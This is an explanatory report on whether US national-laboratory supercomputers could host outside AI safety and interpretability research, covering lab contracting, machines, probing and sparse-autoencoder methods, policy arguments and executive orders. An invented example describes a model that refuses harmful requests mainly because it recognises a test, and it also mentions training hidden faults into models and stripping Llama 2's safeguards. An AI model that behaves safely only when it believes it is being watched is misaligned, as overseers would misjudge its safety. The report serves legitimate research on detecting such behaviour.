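# Whether US national-laboratory computing could host public AI safety and interpretability research

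## The laboratories, their computers and the research they might host

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, whose history goes back to the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. They do research in physics, energy, materials, biology and nuclear weapons, and they run some of the largest publicly owned supercomputers in the world. Some researchers and policy writers also want to use those machines to run large AI models, so that scientists outside the AI companies can examine how the models work and whether they are safe.

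Researchers in two overlapping fields, AI safety and interpretability, would do most of the examining. AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. The companies that build the strongest models do not share those numbers, so outsiders usually study these models through the same text box as any customer. A national laboratory could in principle offer much more access, but whether it could in practice depends a good deal on the laboratory, the machine and the model.

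### Government-owned, contractor-run

Very few of the scientists at these laboratories work for the government. The government usually owns the site, and a university, consortium, company or nonprofit manages it, according to a staff overview from Jefferson Lab, one of the 17 laboratories. For example, the University of California runs Berkeley Lab, Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. DOE itself runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

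The contractor model dates from the Manhattan Project, when the Army used contractors to recruit scientists quickly, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, from the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science. The government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor hires the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. The contractor's fee averages less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs, and less than 1 percent at the laboratories under the Office of Science, according to DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The same office argues that contractors can attract scientists who probably would not take a government job.

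Contractors have some freedom in how they work but less in what they work on. In the contract for Berkeley Lab, the Department of Energy (DOE) requires the university to "accomplish the missions and programs assigned by" DOE. A laboratory director who wanted a large AI safety programme would therefore need DOE to assign it or another sponsor to pay for it.

Ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, answer to DOE's Office of Science and do mainly unclassified work. Their big computers are "user facilities", which the Office defines as open to all interested users regardless of nationality or institution. Reviewers judge proposals on merit, and users who intend to publish pay nothing. Berkeley's computing centre, NERSC, has the strictest policy. It supports open research meant for scientific journals and refuses proprietary, export-controlled and classified work. The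 Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Oak Ridge's largest machines, allows proprietary and export-controlled research under extra security measures, according to its *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024).

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, and their central task is to keep the country's nuclear weapons safe and working. The remaining four laboratories report to other DOE offices.

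Because of its weapons mission, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) divides its computing into an open facility for unclassified work and a physically isolated secure facility. According to LLNL's *New Account Setup*, anyone who wants an account on the secure side needs a Q clearance, DOE's permit for access to nuclear weapons secrets. The open side has its own large machine, Tuolumne, but an outside collaborator needs a host at the laboratory to request an account. The weapons laboratories are therefore not entirely closed, and the boundary often runs between two machines on the same site.

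Oak Ridge has the opposite restriction. OLCF's policy guide forbids users to store or handle any national security information on its systems, and its examples include the design or development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The guide still contains scheduling rules for Titan, a machine from 2012, but OLCF repeats the ban on national security information in its technical documentation. The ban would be a problem for AI safety tests that measure whether a model would help someone build such a weapon, but not for a study of why a model flatters its users.

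### The machines

Five computers come up repeatedly in discussions of the proposal:

- Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, serves open science and in 2022 became the first machine to reach "exascale", the class of the largest supercomputers.
- Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, is Frontier's counterpart, and outside scientists compete for time on both.
- El Capitan, at Livermore in California, does classified work for the nuclear weapons programme.
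- Venado, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, moved from an unclassified network to a classified one in 2025 and runs OpenAI models there.
- Lux, also at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026, and DOE shared the cost with the chipmaker AMD.

Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls Lux the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission to go live. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the mission as a DOE-led programme, created by executive order in November 2025, that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Half of Lux's time goes to that programme and half to paying partners. OLCF markets Lux as an "SI+HPC" supercomputer, where HPC means high-performance computing and SI means "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026.

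Oak Ridge is to receive a larger system, Discovery, which DOE announced together with Lux in the OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* (2025). According to DOE's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), Los Alamos expects two systems, Mission and Vision, to be in full service in 2027 and 2028, and both should support AI agents as well as conventional simulation.

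Computers used to simulate stars and warheads can also run chatbots because both jobs consist largely of simple calculations done in parallel in enormous numbers. Both use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. Das (2024), in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*, credits Oak Ridge researchers with being the first to propose a supercomputer built on GPUs, which became Titan. That history is good evidence that the laboratories know how to build and operate such machines, but much weaker evidence that they know how to study a language model, which is a different skill.

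### What researchers do to a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine these adjustments. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they differ for every text.

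Some safety research doesn't need any of this. For example, a tester can send a model thousands of awkward requests and count the bad answers. Interpretability researchers want to know what produced those answers, so they start by running a text through the model and recording the activations at a chosen layer.

The simplest tool for interpreting the copies is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations indicate that a statement is false. She collects a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, records the activation *h* for each, and fits a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in *h* by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the total separates true from false on statements that weren't used to fit the probe, the information is present in the activations. The model may still not use that information, and the probe may be detecting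 another difference between the two sets, such as sentence length.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get around that. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation *h* as a much longer list *f*, and then rebuilds the original from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so as to minimise

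$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Ideally, each remaining entry corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology. Researchers guess the name by reading the texts that make the entry large. The reconstruction always loses some information. The method also takes a lot of computing time, because the autoencoder has to learn from the activations of a great deal of text.

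Neither tool shows what causes what. To find out, researchers stop the model partway, change an activation, let the remaining layers run and see how the output is affected. They might add a multiple of some direction to *h*, delete that direction, or paste in an activation from a different text. The most drastic intervention is to retrain the model, which alters its weights. One team can train a hidden fault into a model and ask a second team to find it, which is about the only way to test an interpretability method against a known answer.

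An invented example shows why a chat service is no substitute. In a safety test, the tester asks two models, A and B, for help forging an invoice, and both refuse. Suppose each model's activation at one layer is just two numbers. The first, *x*, is high when a request is harmful, and the second, *y*, is high when the conversation looks like a test. The later layers combine them into a score, and the model refuses whenever the score is above zero.

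| | Score formula | In the test (*x* = 1, *y* = 1) | After the researcher sets *y* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3*x* − 1 | 2: refuses | 2: refuses |
| Model B | 0.5*x* + 2.5*y* − 1 | 2: refuses | −0.5: helps with the forgery |

Suppose two models refuse a harmful request equally strongly, Model A because the request is harmful and Model B mostly because it seems to be a test. A researcher using only a chat service cannot tell them apart. A researcher with the weights can train a probe on test and ordinary conversations to locate *y*, the model's internal representation of being tested, and set it to zero. This weakens Model B's refusal much more than Model A's.

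The chat user can reword the request so that it looks less like a test, but she can't check whether this lowered *y*, so she learns little from another refusal. She can also ask the model whether it suspects a test, but its answer will be as doubtful as its other replies. Real models are more complicated than the example. An activation has thousands of numbers, a concept usually spreads across many of them, and deleting the concept can damage other abilities, so a careful researcher also makes random changes of the same size for comparison.

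The researcher in this example needs somebody to run the model on a machine where her code can access the activations. A host would provide this service, and she would not have to own the weights or take them away.

### Three things "hosting" can mean

The least demanding option is to run open-weight models for study. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the laboratory would not have to protect them from theft or negotiate with a company for access. It would provide a large enough machine, staff to keep it running and a way for outside researchers to submit experiments. Their findings may or may not carry over to the stronger models that companies keep closed.

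A laboratory could also train models in order to study them. Researchers would then know exactly what text a model learned from, could save copies at every stage to see when an ability or a fault emerges, and could deliberately introduce faults. Training takes far more computing than running a finished model of the same size. The laboratories have some relevant experience, since they already build "foundation models", which learn from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. The Department of Energy's *DOE is Advancing the AI Innovation Ecosystem* mentions a set of them at Los Alamos for studying viral proteins. But those models are tools for biology research, and training a model in order to study the model itself would involve different choices about data and size.

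A laboratory could also hold closed weights for government study. A company would place a copy of a private model on a laboratory machine, and cleared staff would examine it. Of the three options, only this one gives access to the internals of the strongest models. It also needs the most security, because a stolen copy of the weights could be a disaster for the company. An ordinary open-science machine seems a poor place for them. In its older policy guide, OLCF does not guarantee that one user's data will be inaccessible to other users, and it notes that staff and authorised vendor personnel with administrator rights can read everything on the system. Venado's classified network offers much better protection but shuts out nearly everyone who does interpretability research.

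### Public in what sense

"Public" can mean that taxpayers fund the work, that outside researchers can take part, or that the results are published. El Capitan is publicly funded but hardly public in the other two senses. A company that buys time on Lux uses a government facility and may keep its results private. Work at NERSC is normally public in all three senses. A study of closed weights might exclude outsiders entirely and still lead to published findings, if the company and the government agreed on what to release. If university researchers are to check AI companies' safety claims, they need access and the ability to publish, which public funding alone does not provide.

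The proposal can work only if several conditions hold at once. The machine must have room for the model and run the field's software, much of which is written for Nvidia chips, whereas Frontier and Lux use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel chips. Researchers must be able to get time on the machine in a form that suits a series of small experiments, each based on the results of the last. The laboratory must employ, or be able to hire, people who understand language models well enough to help. Security must match whatever the machine holds, but each measure that makes a company more willing to hand over its model's weights also makes the machine harder for outside scientists to use.

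The work must also fit the laboratory's mission. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for centers that meet a special long-term research need which the government's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. DOE reviews each center at least every five years and must consider alternative sources each time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) lists "mission creep", the drift of such centers into new activities, among the issues for Congress.

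Some AI safety work already falls within the mission of the Department of Energy (DOE). Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes building testbeds for AI tools and testing models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and against cyberattacks on the power grid. DOE has handled these dangers in other forms for decades. Interpretability research, such as working out why a model refuses a request, is further from the laboratories' founding purposes. An advocate would have to persuade DOE that the government needs this research and that universities and companies will not supply it on their own.

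## Policy arguments for and against using the laboratories

Most people who have written about this proposal did so while arguing over whether the US government should build its own AI capacity. They listed safety research as one of several goals, and the national laboratories as one of several places to pursue it. An argument for public AI research can therefore be sound without showing that Oak Ridge or Livermore should do the work.

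### Hammond's Manhattan Project

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the policy writer Samuel Hammond called for a crash programme on the scale of the wartime bomb project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) gives his five functions for it:

- bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols
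- build government-owned data centres behind an "air gap", with no connection to outside networks
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities
- give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the "innards" of large models
- provide a cloud platform where the government can train models for its own use

Hammond suggested that DOE's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, which was a headquarters office rather than a laboratory, could oversee the data centres. He was also willing to put the project's officials in another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

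It is hard to keep computers air-gapped while regularly admitting visiting academics. Hammond's answer was to sort research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could do low-risk work freely. For models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The riskiest training runs could happen only in government data centres, some of them top secret, while the others would mostly serve interpretability research. But outside scientists would probably most want to examine the models in the top-secret centres, and Hammond did not explain how those scientists would get in.

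His argument for the testbeds is economic:

1. Interpretability research takes a lot of labour, a lot of computing and unrestricted access to large models.
2. Few researchers have the access, and fewer have the computing.
3. Companies will not fill the gap, because they have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but perform worse.
4. The government can afford research that has no commercial return.
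5. Therefore the government should build the facilities and let outside researchers use them.

Later evidence has weakened Hammond's claim about companies the most. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow's 2025 review published by the Federation of American Scientists, credits the leading AI companies with several research milestones and with designing systems that are easier to understand. It also cites company projections that reliable understanding of a model's internals could still be five to ten years away. Hammond's argument still holds in a weaker form, because there is a market failure if companies do less research than the public needs, even if they do some. The companies' own research doesn't address his separate point about outsiders' access.

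Hammond also wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, to learn early what was coming. He acknowledged that this could produce the superintelligence he feared. Someone can support the testbeds and still reject this proposal.

### Ball on computing and Poneman on institutions

Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, argued in The Hill article *The case for federally funded AI research* that universities could no longer afford to work on the largest models and that companies had good reasons to keep their best findings secret. Basic questions, such as when a model memorises its training text, might therefore go unanswered in public. He argued that grants alone would not help, because GPUs were scarce and giving researchers more money to buy them would make the shortage worse. Ball concluded that the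 federal government should build facilities for research on interpretability, safety and alignment (making models act in accordance with human values), and require users only to publish their results.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball illustrated the shortage by comparing Stanford, which had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips in early 2024, with Meta, which expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. His evidence for secrecy was much weaker. In both pieces he relied on a remark by one unnamed employee of an AI company, who had told a podcaster that nothing worth reading gets published any more.

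Ball used DOE's supercomputers as evidence that the federal government can run such facilities, but he didn't propose using them. He wrote that Frontier lacks the very fast internal connections needed to train the largest models efficiently. That objection applies to training, not to running a finished model for study. Ball preferred the National AI Research Resource, a computing programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose planners put its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

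Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, argued in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that DOE could help both to develop AI and to make it safe. He thought the Manhattan Project comparison "breaks down rather quickly", because private companies now have most of the people, intellectual property and money. He based his case instead on what the project had left behind: a system of contractors under federal supervision, nearly 80 years of practice in protecting nuclear secrets, and three of the world's fastest computers.

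Poneman's best example is Idaho National Laboratory. It helps several competing companies design nuclear reactors, and it keeps each company's secrets by assigning separate teams of scientists and signing strict confidentiality agreements. A laboratory that held closed weights from both OpenAI and Anthropic would need a similar arrangement. But reactor designers go to Idaho for expertise they lack, and it is less obvious what an AI company would gain by sharing its most valuable secret with a laboratory.

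### Is DOE the only place that could do it?

Some supporters go further and claim that DOE is uniquely suited to the job. They were usually promoting Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), DOE's 2024 plan to build powerful AI models for science and national security. In *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role*, Kaushik (2023) told a Senate committee that DOE's computing made it "uniquely positioned" to deliver dependable AI, and that its tools could test and validate other developers' models. Stevens (2024), a computer scientist at Argonne, called DOE the world's largest producer of scientific data in slides from May 2024. He also said that regulators would need expertise independent of the AI industry, and that DOE could supply it as a "trusted neutral party".

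The claim about computing is wrong today if it means that DOE has more than anyone else. In its summary of FASST, quoted in Daily Energy Insider's *Energy Dept. unveils AI roadmap for science, energy, and national security*, DOE conceded that parts of the government's AI capability "currently lag industry". People with long careers in scientific computing are blunter. Gary Grider of Los Alamos, in *From Leader to Fast Follower through the Barren Cloudy HPL Valley* (2025), described his field as a small niche that must now follow the AI industry. Reed (2026), in *HPC In An AI World*, wrote that "we in HPC are poor and our market is small". DOE may still have enough computing for safety research.

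The claim about data is stronger but applies to less of the research. A tester who asks a model how to make a weapon has to know whether the answer is correct, and the people who know often hold clearances. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) wrote in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* that much of the relevant information about biological weapons is classified and few people can judge a model's answers. DOE has people who can judge answers about nuclear weapons, but neither they nor the scientific data would help much with most interpretability research.

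DOE doesn't sell chatbots, so it would be more independent than a company that tests its own product. But it isn't a neutral party, because it does business with companies that profit from AI. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado, and AMD shared the cost of Lux.

### Advice to DOE on safety testing

In September 2024, DOE asked the public for advice on the plan in its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology*. Several respondents wanted DOE to test models for safety, but they disagreed about how much outsiders should see.

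Hanke and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed four steps for DOE. It should first define which abilities could help cause a pandemic, then set measurable risk thresholds before any testing starts. It should then run repeatable tests before a model's release, and finally match each threshold to a countermeasure, from screening users to stopping development. They wanted DOE to keep the riskiest models in secure government testbeds and to withhold the test questions and answers, which attackers could use as a "misuse roadmap".

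Mozilla (2024) asked DOE to make FASST's work public by default and to work with the open-source community to look for vulnerabilities. The advocacy group Public Knowledge took a middle position. In its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), Nicholas Garcia argued that open weights let independent experts examine a model, and that DOE could manage the risks with safety tests and phased releases.

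These positions overlap, since the Johns Hopkins group wanted most biological data to stay open and reserved secrecy for pandemic-level risks. They differ on open weights. Hanke and colleagues pointed to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that became significantly more likely to give out information on biological weapons after someone removed its safeguards. A laboratory could test for weapons knowledge on a closed machine and do most interpretability research on an open one. It would still have to decide where to run a study that involves both, such as one on how a model stores its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

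Respondents said less about AI safety in the broader sense. An exception is the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), which urged DOE to test for failures that happen without any malicious user, and to work with the government's AI Safety Institute and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. DOE itself planned to learn about safety partly by building "frontier-class" models for science, which would show it how to predict and manage unexpected behaviour. The safety plan therefore depended on whether DOE could build such models.

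### Lockwood's case against

Glenn Lockwood doubts that it could, and he has worked on both sides. He left a job at NERSC, Berkeley Lab's computing centre, later supported AI training clusters at Microsoft, and now works for the data company VAST. He answered DOE's request in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024). Together with his other posts, the argument is roughly this:

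1. Industry leads the government in AI investment, scale and talent, and the government will not catch up.
2. DOE takes years to buy a computer and companies take months, so DOE's plans are out of date before it can carry them out.
3. DOE's experts cite the success of small scientific models to justify building enormous ones, which companies already build on a scale DOE cannot match.
4. Therefore DOE cannot lead in AI, and should adapt its methods and pace to industry's.

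Lockwood's best-known estimate is that Frontier, with no other work running, would have needed three to six months to train Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's supercomputer took 54 days. He put the speed of Meta's machine at about 950 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic that physicists use. Frontier reaches about 1,200 on that measure, so a supercomputer's speed in high-precision arithmetic is a poor guide to its usefulness for AI. Frontier's disadvantage must come from something else, perhaps its low-precision arithmetic or the connections that Ball worried about.

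The estimate is a good reason for DOE not to train a rival to Llama, but it has little bearing on running and studying Llama. Lockwood has since argued, in the talk *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), that companies now get better results from cleverer training than from ever-larger models. He warned that the talk mixed fact, extrapolation and opinion. Microsoft and Amazon were still building giant clusters, which he attributed mostly to sunk cost.

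In the talk, Lockwood guessed from OpenAI's prices that an exceptionally large model from February 2025 needed about 120 GPUs to answer a prompt. Aurora has 63,744 GPUs. They are of a different make, and the guess could be well off, but it would have to be several hundred times too low for a model like that to be too big for Aurora.

Lockwood's complaint about pace has plenty of support. In *ISC’24 recap* (2024), he noted that El Capitan took about seven years from the start of procurement to its first appearance in the world rankings. Poneman, who favours DOE, also gave six years as its normal cycle for new supercomputers, when Nvidia and AMD were promising new AI chips every year. Some of Lockwood's other comparisons are less fair. He compared Frontier's four years, counted from DOE's request for bids, with the under three weeks that xAI and Nvidia took to get a machine running, counted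 from the arrival of the first rack.

Lockwood also gave the counterexample of Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine in Bristol, England, which went from first discussions to a partial system in the rankings in nine months. A public body therefore seems able to procure a machine quickly, at least if it is mid-sized and built from hardware already on its way to market.

The charge of confusion is partly fair. In slides from September 2024, Stevens (2024) introduced "foundation models" with GPT-4, which he put at about 1.8 trillion parameters, and then mentioned early efforts at DOE laboratories to build foundation models for science. According to Lockwood, successful scientific foundation models have a few billion parameters and take a couple of hours to train. The term covers both kinds, but experience with small models is weak evidence that an institution can build large ones. Lockwood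 advised DOE to leave the largest models to industry and use its scientific data to train small ones. By late 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) was planning a consortium that would start by preparing the laboratories' data, which is closer to his advice.

Lockwood compared two ways to build a model. He did not consider having a laboratory let outside scientists examine a model built by someone else. Most of what he wrote about scale doesn't apply to that option, but his concern about talent does. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he called the workforce the biggest hurdle and denied that the government could overcome it just by spending more.

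Lockwood also gave a reason to doubt that companies would lend their models willingly. A traditional supplier such as AMD makes money by helping DOE, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic has its own goals and lacks staff time more than money. DOE would have to offer something other than money, and Lockwood thought it "not self-evident" why these companies would want to partner with it. This is a problem for Poneman's Idaho model, which depends on willing companies, but not for Hammond's proposal, which would compel them.

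Lockwood still sees a role for government in AI safety. His running notes list "trustworthiness, safety, and security", alongside AI for science, among the areas where government has a unique interest. In his reply to DOE, he called a partnership on safe and trustworthy AI "a key area of promise" because DOE has decades of experience in keeping public trust in nuclear technology. He was not endorsing an interpretability testbed, but his main argument does not rule one out.

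### Supporters who look elsewhere

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo supports public interpretability research but does not mention DOE. It recommends that the government fund interpretability as a strategic priority, sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. It names as partners the military research agency DARPA, NSF, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Two years earlier, however, another member of the same organisation had called DOE uniquely positioned.

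The omission is weak evidence against using the laboratories, because the author offered the three agencies as examples and gave no reason for leaving DOE out. Still, it suggests DOE was not the obvious home for this research, even to someone who wanted federal laboratories involved. DARPA and NSF have since moved toward supporting such research. In June 2026, DARPA asked universities for ideas about a research programme in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. According to Almeida (2026), DARPA runs the programme with NSF, and it covers interpretability.

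In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, one fellow proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to check the government's standards for evaluating advanced AI. Sixteen of DOE's laboratories are such centers, so they could be appointed, though the department could instead choose centers that other agencies sponsor.

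### Facts and judgments

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle it:

| Disputed premise | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| DOE's machines can run the models worth studying | The models' memory needs, the machines' specifications and trial runs |
| Outside researchers cannot do this work now | What they have published, on which models and with whose computers |
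| DOE is too slow | Dates of recent purchases and waiting times for machine time |
| DOE cannot get the experts | Vacancies, pay, departures and publications |
| DOE can protect closed weights | Security tests and its record with companies' secrets |

Hammond's market-failure premise is only partly factual. Anyone can count what companies spend on interpretability and what they publish, but whether that is too little depends on a value judgment about how well the public should understand a technology before companies sell it.

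Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, argues that AI controlled by billionaires and corporations will tend to serve their interests, and that society needs a public option as a counterbalance. Lockwood replied, "Ideally sure, but practical hurdles make this untenable". Since his objection is practical, better evidence about the laboratories might change his mind.

People could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about Hammond's wish to compel companies. Some might think a company that builds a dangerous model owes the public a look inside, while others might not trust any government with that much control over AI, let alone a department that maintains nuclear weapons. Lockwood shares some of this distrust. When the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argued that publicly owned AI would be free from conflicts of interest and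 the whims of powerful citizens, Lockwood called the idea "patently absurd", given how Americans pay for election campaigns.

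## Laws and orders: what DOE has been told to do about AI safety

Hammond wanted the government to compel AI companies to cooperate. Congress could give DOE a lasting power to do that but has not. Most of the department's specific duties on AI safety have come from presidents, who can direct it to use the powers and money it already has. A new president can cancel those directions on the first day in office.

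These duties mostly concern misuse testing, which means checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Testers can do much of this without access to the model's internals, by asking it questions and having experts grade the answers. A laboratory ordered to test for misuse might acquire machines that would also suit interpretability research, but its managers would need another justification for using them that way.

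### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(b) gave the energy secretary until July 26, 2024 (270 days) to develop a plan for AI testbeds and evaluation tools and to carry it out as far as the law and available funds allowed.

At a minimum, DOE had to build tools to assess whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools had to work on both existing models and those expected in the near future. DOE also had to develop guardrails, or safeguards in a model, to reduce these risks.

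All of this is misuse testing and prevention. Section 4.1(b) does not mention interpretability, and it requires DOE to do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A team could probably have justified a probe that detects when a model is using knowledge of nerve agents, since the probe might become a guardrail, but would have had more trouble justifying a study of why models flatter their users.

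Elsewhere, the order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that evades human control through deception, but DOE's list omits that danger. The phrase "at a minimum" arguably left DOE free to add it, although the word "solely" suggests otherwise.

The order didn't supply DOE with any models either. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their safety tests, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. They did not have to hand them over. DOE could test open-weight models, but it needed a company's consent to test closed ones.

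The Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023) lists the department's other duties under the order, such as building foundation models with outside partners and training new researchers. DOE also promised to keep Summit, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge, running through October 2024 and to offer time on it via the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the programme that Ball preferred. This helped outside scientists, but DOE did not reserve the time for safety research.

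On the day of the deadline, the White House announced that DOE had expanded its testbeds and was using them to evaluate the safety and security of AI models.

### The 2024 memorandum

A year after the order, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. DOE would lead on nuclear risks. Its main tasks had deadlines counted from October 24, 2024:

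| Task for DOE | Days allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to develop a capability for rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risks | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| Plan future classified chemical and biological tests with other agencies | 210 | May 22, 2025 |
| Set up a pilot project able to run such tests | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
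| Send the president a first annual assessment of nuclear and radiological results | 270 | July 21, 2025 |

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, before any of these dates.

For the nuclear task, DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had to maintain infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It had to write and update automated tests, and build an interface where people could try to provoke dangerous answers. It also had to prepare the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models, including those owned by companies, to its facilities quickly and securely.

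NNSA would have 30 days after receiving a model to complete the initial evaluation. Testers would examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Someone with bad intentions might also fine-tune a stolen or open-weight model.

A facility like this would have most of what a researcher needs to study closed weights: secure machines, a legal procedure for receiving a company's model, and staff who can retrain it. Recording activations would probably require only modest technical additions. But under the memorandum, the facility would measure only nuclear and radiological risks. The results would go to the AI Safety Institute and, in summary, to the president, with no requirement to publish them. The memorandum also did not require any company to supply a model.

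Under a separate paragraph, eight agencies, including DOE, "shall, as appropriate", prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness and seek partners in universities, industry and civil society. This work "may include research on interpretability", along with privacy technology, formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification) and several other subjects. The paragraph sets no deadline and assigns no facility. An official could have cited it to support funding interpretability research at Oak Ridge, but it did not require anyone to fund that research.

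The memorandum also required DOE to consider the needs of large-scale AI when it planned new computing facilities for scientific research and intelligence analysis. It assigned classified testing to DOE, and it assigned NSF to share computing with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through the National AI Research Resource.

### What survived 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revoking order also required his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. A second order three days later directed officials to look for actions taken under the Biden order that might hinder American dominance in AI. It is unclear how much of the 2024 memorandum still binds DOE.

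Revocation removed the instruction to build testbeds, but it did not close the testbeds or take away any power that Congress had granted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes DOE responsible for controlling restricted data, so the department has a reason to find out whether a chatbot can piece together weapons secrets, whatever the president thinks about AI safety. Testing AI for nuclear risks therefore has the strongest legal basis of the duties in the Biden documents.

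The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 comes closer to covering interpretability. It created an AI research programme at DOE whose topics include trustworthy AI, with "algorithmic explainability" and safety among the examples. Explainability is an older and broader term for methods that account for a system's decisions, and it includes interpretability research. A laboratory director accused of straying from the lab's mission could cite this law.

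The law would be of limited help to the director. Its programme is for AI relevant to DOE's own mission, it authorised funding only through fiscal year 2025, and Congress wrote it before ChatGPT existed. It does not require DOE to study large language models or to open a machine to people who do. Still, it suggests that a DOE interpretability programme would need money and a willing secretary more than a new law.

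The Trump administration set out its own priorities in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan recommends actions to agencies but has no legal force of its own. Unlike section 4.1(b), it explicitly calls for research on interpretability, as well as on controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. It recommends that DARPA lead this work with CAISI and NSF, the same three partners named in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. DARPA's AI Forge programme, which it runs with NSF, fits the plan's description.

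DOE's part in the plan is smaller. It should invest with NSF in testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings, partly to help bring those systems to market. It should also help develop the science of AI evaluation and join other agencies in organising a hackathon where academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have relevant expertise.

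The plan is stronger evidence than the memo that DOE is not the obvious home for this research. The White House wanted more interpretability work and had 17 laboratories available, but it gave the lead to DARPA, a military research agency that mostly funds research done by others. DARPA could still fund work at one of the laboratories or pay for time on its machines. DOE's largest AI assignment since then, the Genesis Mission, aims to use AI to speed up science.

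### Two bills from the previous Congress

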